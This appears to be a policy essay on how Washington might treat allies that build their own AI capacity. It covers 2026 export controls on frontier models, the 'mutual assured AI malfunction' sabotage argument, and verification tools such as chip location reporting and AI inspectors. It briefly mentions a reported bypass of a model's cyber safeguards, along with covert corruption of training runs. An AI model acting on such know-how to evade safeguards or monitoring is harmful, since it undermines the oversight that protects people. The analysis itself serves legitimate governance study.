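On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order, which covered foreigners living in the United States and even Anthropic's own foreign staff, set off the European debate about a "kill switch". Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. According to Anthropic, the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. Amazon and other companies had raised the concern, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in *US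 Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*.

The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on the 30th. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* reports that, in return, Anthropic promised to address security risks in the models and work with the government on standards for future ones. Meanwhile, OpenAI agreed to a government request to release GPT-5.6 Sol at first only to partners the administration had approved. Companies also withhold models on their own initiative, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April (Mint's *Anthropic ‘abruptly’ disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*).

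The United States withheld a frontier model from foreigners for eighteen days because it feared cyberattacks. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Nothing in the published record suggests that the United States wanted to hold back foreign AI developers. This only partly reassures a hedger, because the order treated allies and adversaries alike. Officials probably aimed it at foreigners because export law gives them power over foreigners, whatever their country's relations with Washington. An ally could be cut off again for reasons unrelated to its own behaviour.

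### Why Washington might encourage hedging

A government that wants its own AI capacity is a valuable customer for US chipmakers. It buys chips before it needs them and has to keep replacing them because they lose value every year, which keeps it dependent on the United States. If Washington refused to sell, that government might buy from Huawei instead and help a Chinese rival grow. Nvidia reportedly lobbied against the November rule on similar grounds, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States (The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026)).

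The administration is already promoting such sales. On the day BIS released its new rule, the Commerce Department named the first 33 groups of companies in its export programme, which offers foreign buyers complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, a Chinese report, notes that the groups get priority in licensing and help with finance. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) reports that the State Department launched a programme in August to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies.

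A country that buys the whole package from the American AI Exports Program, models included, becomes more dependent and gains no fallback. A hedger would want the chips without the models. Since 30 November companies have been able to apply to sell only the parts a customer wants, so the programme could serve a hedger too. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argue that the government should use the programme as a tool of foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. If officials followed this advice, they might well attach more conditions to chips for a country that planned to replace American models.

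If the commercial argument is right, Washington will sell a hedger American hardware, as it was willing to sell Saudi Arabia reactors, but it may not welcome the independence that the hardware is supposed to provide.

### Why Washington might ignore hedging

A European or Japanese model a year behind the frontier would be no better than the open-weight models that anyone can download, so stopping it would annoy an ally and cost American companies sales without making the United States any safer. BIS seems to see little reason to try. In November it formally dropped the Biden administration's control on exporting model parameters, and its new limits on computing power apply to customers from China and other embargoed countries.

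A leading state is less likely to be indifferent to a model that is dangerous in itself. A model that can break into a hospital's computers can still do so when a better one exists. In June the US government treated a possible way around Fable 5's safeguards as a national security matter. If open-weight models stay three to nine months behind the frontier, someone will publish one about as capable as Fable 5 by March 2027, perhaps without any safeguards. Washington would then have little to gain by suppressing a similar European model, though it might still object if Europe published such a model first.

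The US government also cares whether an ally's data centres give China access to computing power, no matter how modest the ally's own model is. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. The company denies diverting chips to China, but the dispute added to the pressure for the November rule, which now covers every company in Malaysia without an American parent company.

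### Why Washington might suppress hedging, and the sabotage argument

The United States would have a much stronger motive to interfere if AI near the frontier could make one state militarily dominant. The best-known argument of this kind concerns rivals rather than allies. In March 2025 AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang predicted that states would sabotage any rival that tried to gain dominance through AI. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear superpower dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return.

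*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states would have reason to act before a rival finished building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone had superintelligence might develop weapons that no rival could match, such as cyberattacks that disable a whole country's infrastructure or sensors that reveal every nuclear submarine. It could then dictate terms to everyone else. If the state lost control of the system, other states would also be in danger.

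They also think sabotage would be fairly easy. A rival could start by spying, then secretly corrupt a training run or make chips fail, as the Stuxnet computer worm did to Iranian centrifuges. If that was not enough, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb it. Burying a data centre would not solve the problem, in their view, because construction would take three to five times as long, cost several hundred billion dollars and give saboteurs more time. A government that expected all this would not try for dominance.

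In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, separates the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is. Delaney uses the United States as the leader and China as the rival.

| Claim | Delaney's estimate | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% | Even a superintelligence may be unable to neutralise China's nuclear weapons |
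| If so, China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months | about 60% | China may fear war, or expect to catch up quickly instead |
| If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | It may continue in protected or scattered data centres, or think China is bluffing |

Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 per cent. Even if Delaney were certain that China would expect to lose its power, the total would rise only to 36 per cent. The estimate is imprecise because he treats the claims as largely independent, while also noting that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce American response.

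The lack of a clear line in AI development that would trigger an attack seems to me an especially serious objection to the comparison with nuclear history. An attack on enrichment plants has a fairly obvious trigger, such as uranium enriched to 60 per cent, but a leader in AI could increase the size of its training runs gradually so that no single step justified an attack. Delaney replies that uncertainty can also deter, because a leader that does not know where the line is may stay well away from it. That is a reasonable point about caution, but vague lines also make it easier for governments to misread each other.

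The strikes on Iran support the idea that governments will destroy a rival's project if they fear it enough. They are weaker evidence about superpowers because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. China would risk nuclear war if it bombed a data centre in Texas, unlike Israel when it bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, or Israel and the United States when they bombed Iran in 2025.

### Whether the argument applies to a small ally

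Delaney writes that the logic applies to any pair of rival countries, but it applies poorly to the United States and a small ally. An ally that keeps a model several months behind the frontier is not trying to dominate, and the United States would not expect to lose its position because of it. The concern about losing control could apply to any country, but a state behind the frontier would usually reach dangerous capabilities after the leaders had.

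The United States would be less tolerant of an ally that got close to the frontier. It would still have no reason to bomb the ally, because it could delay new chips, refuse access to the best models or threaten to reconsider its military commitments. The ally would be much more likely to back down than China, which makes its own chips and has its own nuclear weapons. South Korea gave up the French reprocessing plant in 1976 under this sort of pressure. That history fits Leicht's expectation that American intelligence agencies would start to worry once a European project succeeded.

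A small American ally could also face sabotage from China or Russia. They would see a frontier project in Europe as an addition to American power, and sabotaging it would carry less risk than attacking the United States. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage AI projects, because it cannot otherwise compete. A government that hopes to hedge against Washington may therefore need American protection for its data centres.

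An international pause at the frontier would be the most awkward time for a hedger, because the hedger would start to catch up simply by continuing its existing work. Other governments might begin to see a permanent national laboratory as a way around the agreement. Volpe's trade-off, in which a state's promises become harder to believe as its capability grows, would then apply to the hedger even though its plans had not changed.

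### What inspectors could check

Nuclear safeguards work because inspectors can measure the material they care about. Outsiders can find a large data centre as easily as a large enrichment plant, and someone let inside could count the chips. But the same chips might be used to answer a tax office's letters one week and to train a new model the next, with no visible change to the building.

Inspectors would also struggle to judge how much the chips could achieve, because algorithms keep improving. Suppose governments agreed to report every training run above 10^26 calculations. If efficiency improved threefold a year, after three years a developer could reach the same capability with about 4 × 10^24 calculations and would not have to report the run. The agency would have to lower the threshold 27-fold to cover models of the same capability, and many more companies would then have to report.

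Another difficulty is that a state can hand over a trained model and keep a copy, whereas if Iran ships its uranium abroad, it no longer has it. An inspector could confirm that a data centre had stopped a training run but could hardly prove that nobody had saved the model.

AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, and no treaty obliges governments to declare their chips or let foreigners examine their training runs. Several partial substitutes exist or seem feasible.

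A government could declare the number and location of its advanced chips and describe its largest training runs. Few companies make such chips, so outsiders could check the declaration against sales records. Washington already collects some of this information under the November rule. Suppliers must find out who uses a foreign data centre, and if its operator will not say, BIS presumes that the suppliers know of a prohibited use. These checks cover the customers but reveal little about the models they train.

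**Chip monitoring.** Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building location reporting into the chips' software. The Tech Portal reports that the US government has hidden trackers in some shipments to catch smugglers. Location reports would show that chips had not gone to China, which is the assurance Washington most often asks for, but they would not show what the chips were calculating. Software that reported more, or let the supplier switch the chips off, would reassure Washington further, but a fallback that the supplier could switch off would not protect a state if that supplier cut it off.

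Argentina and Brazil reassured each other through a joint inspectorate after both had mastered enrichment. France and Germany could do the same with their AI programmes, but the country that most needs reassuring is the United States. Inspections between Europe and the United States would have to be one-sided, because American companies would be unlikely to open their laboratories in exchange for access to a weaker European programme.

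To get around secrecy, Hendrycks and colleagues propose having an AI system examine code and commands inside a data centre and report only whether the project complied with the agreed limits. They call the idea speculative. Both sides would have to trust the inspecting system, but each would suspect the other of tampering with it. A simple version might still work between allies, where a wrong answer would do less damage.

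These tools are probably good enough for a small ally that stays well below the frontier. Washington mainly wants to know that its chips are not serving Chinese companies, and customer records and location checks can show that fairly well. The tools become inadequate as the ally approaches the frontier, because Washington would then want to know what the next training run was for. Delaney similarly argues that an agreement between rivals to slow down could last only with verification, because without it each would feel pressure to break the agreement first.

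### Four predictions

The nuclear cases suggest how a leading state would respond to different AI hedgers. The table shows the response to a programme serious enough to worry about.

| | Visible programme | Hidden programme |
|---|---|---|
| **Ally** | Washington accepts it, with conditions, while it stays behind the frontier. *Japan after 1977* | Washington demands that the ally stop and threatens its supplies or the alliance. *South Korea in the 1970s* |
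| **Adversary** | Washington denies it technology and may bargain. Sabotage or force becomes likely near the frontier. *Iran, 2015 to 2025* | Sabotage or force, if someone finds the programme in time. *Syria in 2007* |

I am most confident in the prediction for a visible ally. American policy in late 2026 already resembles it, since Japan and most of Europe can buy chips and the Emirates can usually get a licence. But the consent Japan received was for a plant it had already built, while South Korea is still asking for the right to build one. An ally may therefore do better if its data centres are running before Washington decides what to allow.

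The prediction for an ally that hedges in secret rests mainly on South Korea, which hid its weapons programme but not its contract for the French plant. An AI equivalent might be a government that claimed to run only public services on its chips while secretly trying to match the frontier, or one that let Chinese companies use them. The United States would probably respond by stopping chip deliveries. The Vanguard USA reports that countries which tolerate evasion of the November rule may also face import restrictions.

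Iran's record supports the prediction for a visible adversary, both in the 2015 agreement and in the attacks that followed its enrichment to 60 per cent. By 2025 its programme was only partly visible, because inspections had ended at some plants. Iraq's case suggests that an attack can come much earlier, since Israel bombed an inspected reactor there before it had started operating. The case of North Korea, whose artillery could hit Seoul, suggests that an attack may not come at all. China is the only visible adversary near the AI frontier, and it has a nuclear arsenal. The United States has so far restricted China's access to chips, though it allows limited sales of the less advanced H200 under licence.

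Syria supports the prediction for a hidden adversary, but it is a single case and the attacker was Israel, which feared the reactor more than the United States did. An AI programme may also be easier to hide. Syria had to build its reactor in one place, whereas a developer can rent chips in another country through an intermediary or split a training run among several data centres. That gives Washington a reason to watch its allies' customers as closely as it watches its adversaries.

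Brazil and Argentina fit neither row well. Their secret plants put them at odds with the United States, which withheld technology from them, but they were not its enemies. Brazil may be in a similar position again. Like Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, it now needs American licences for advanced AI chips because BIS is worried about where those chips will go next.
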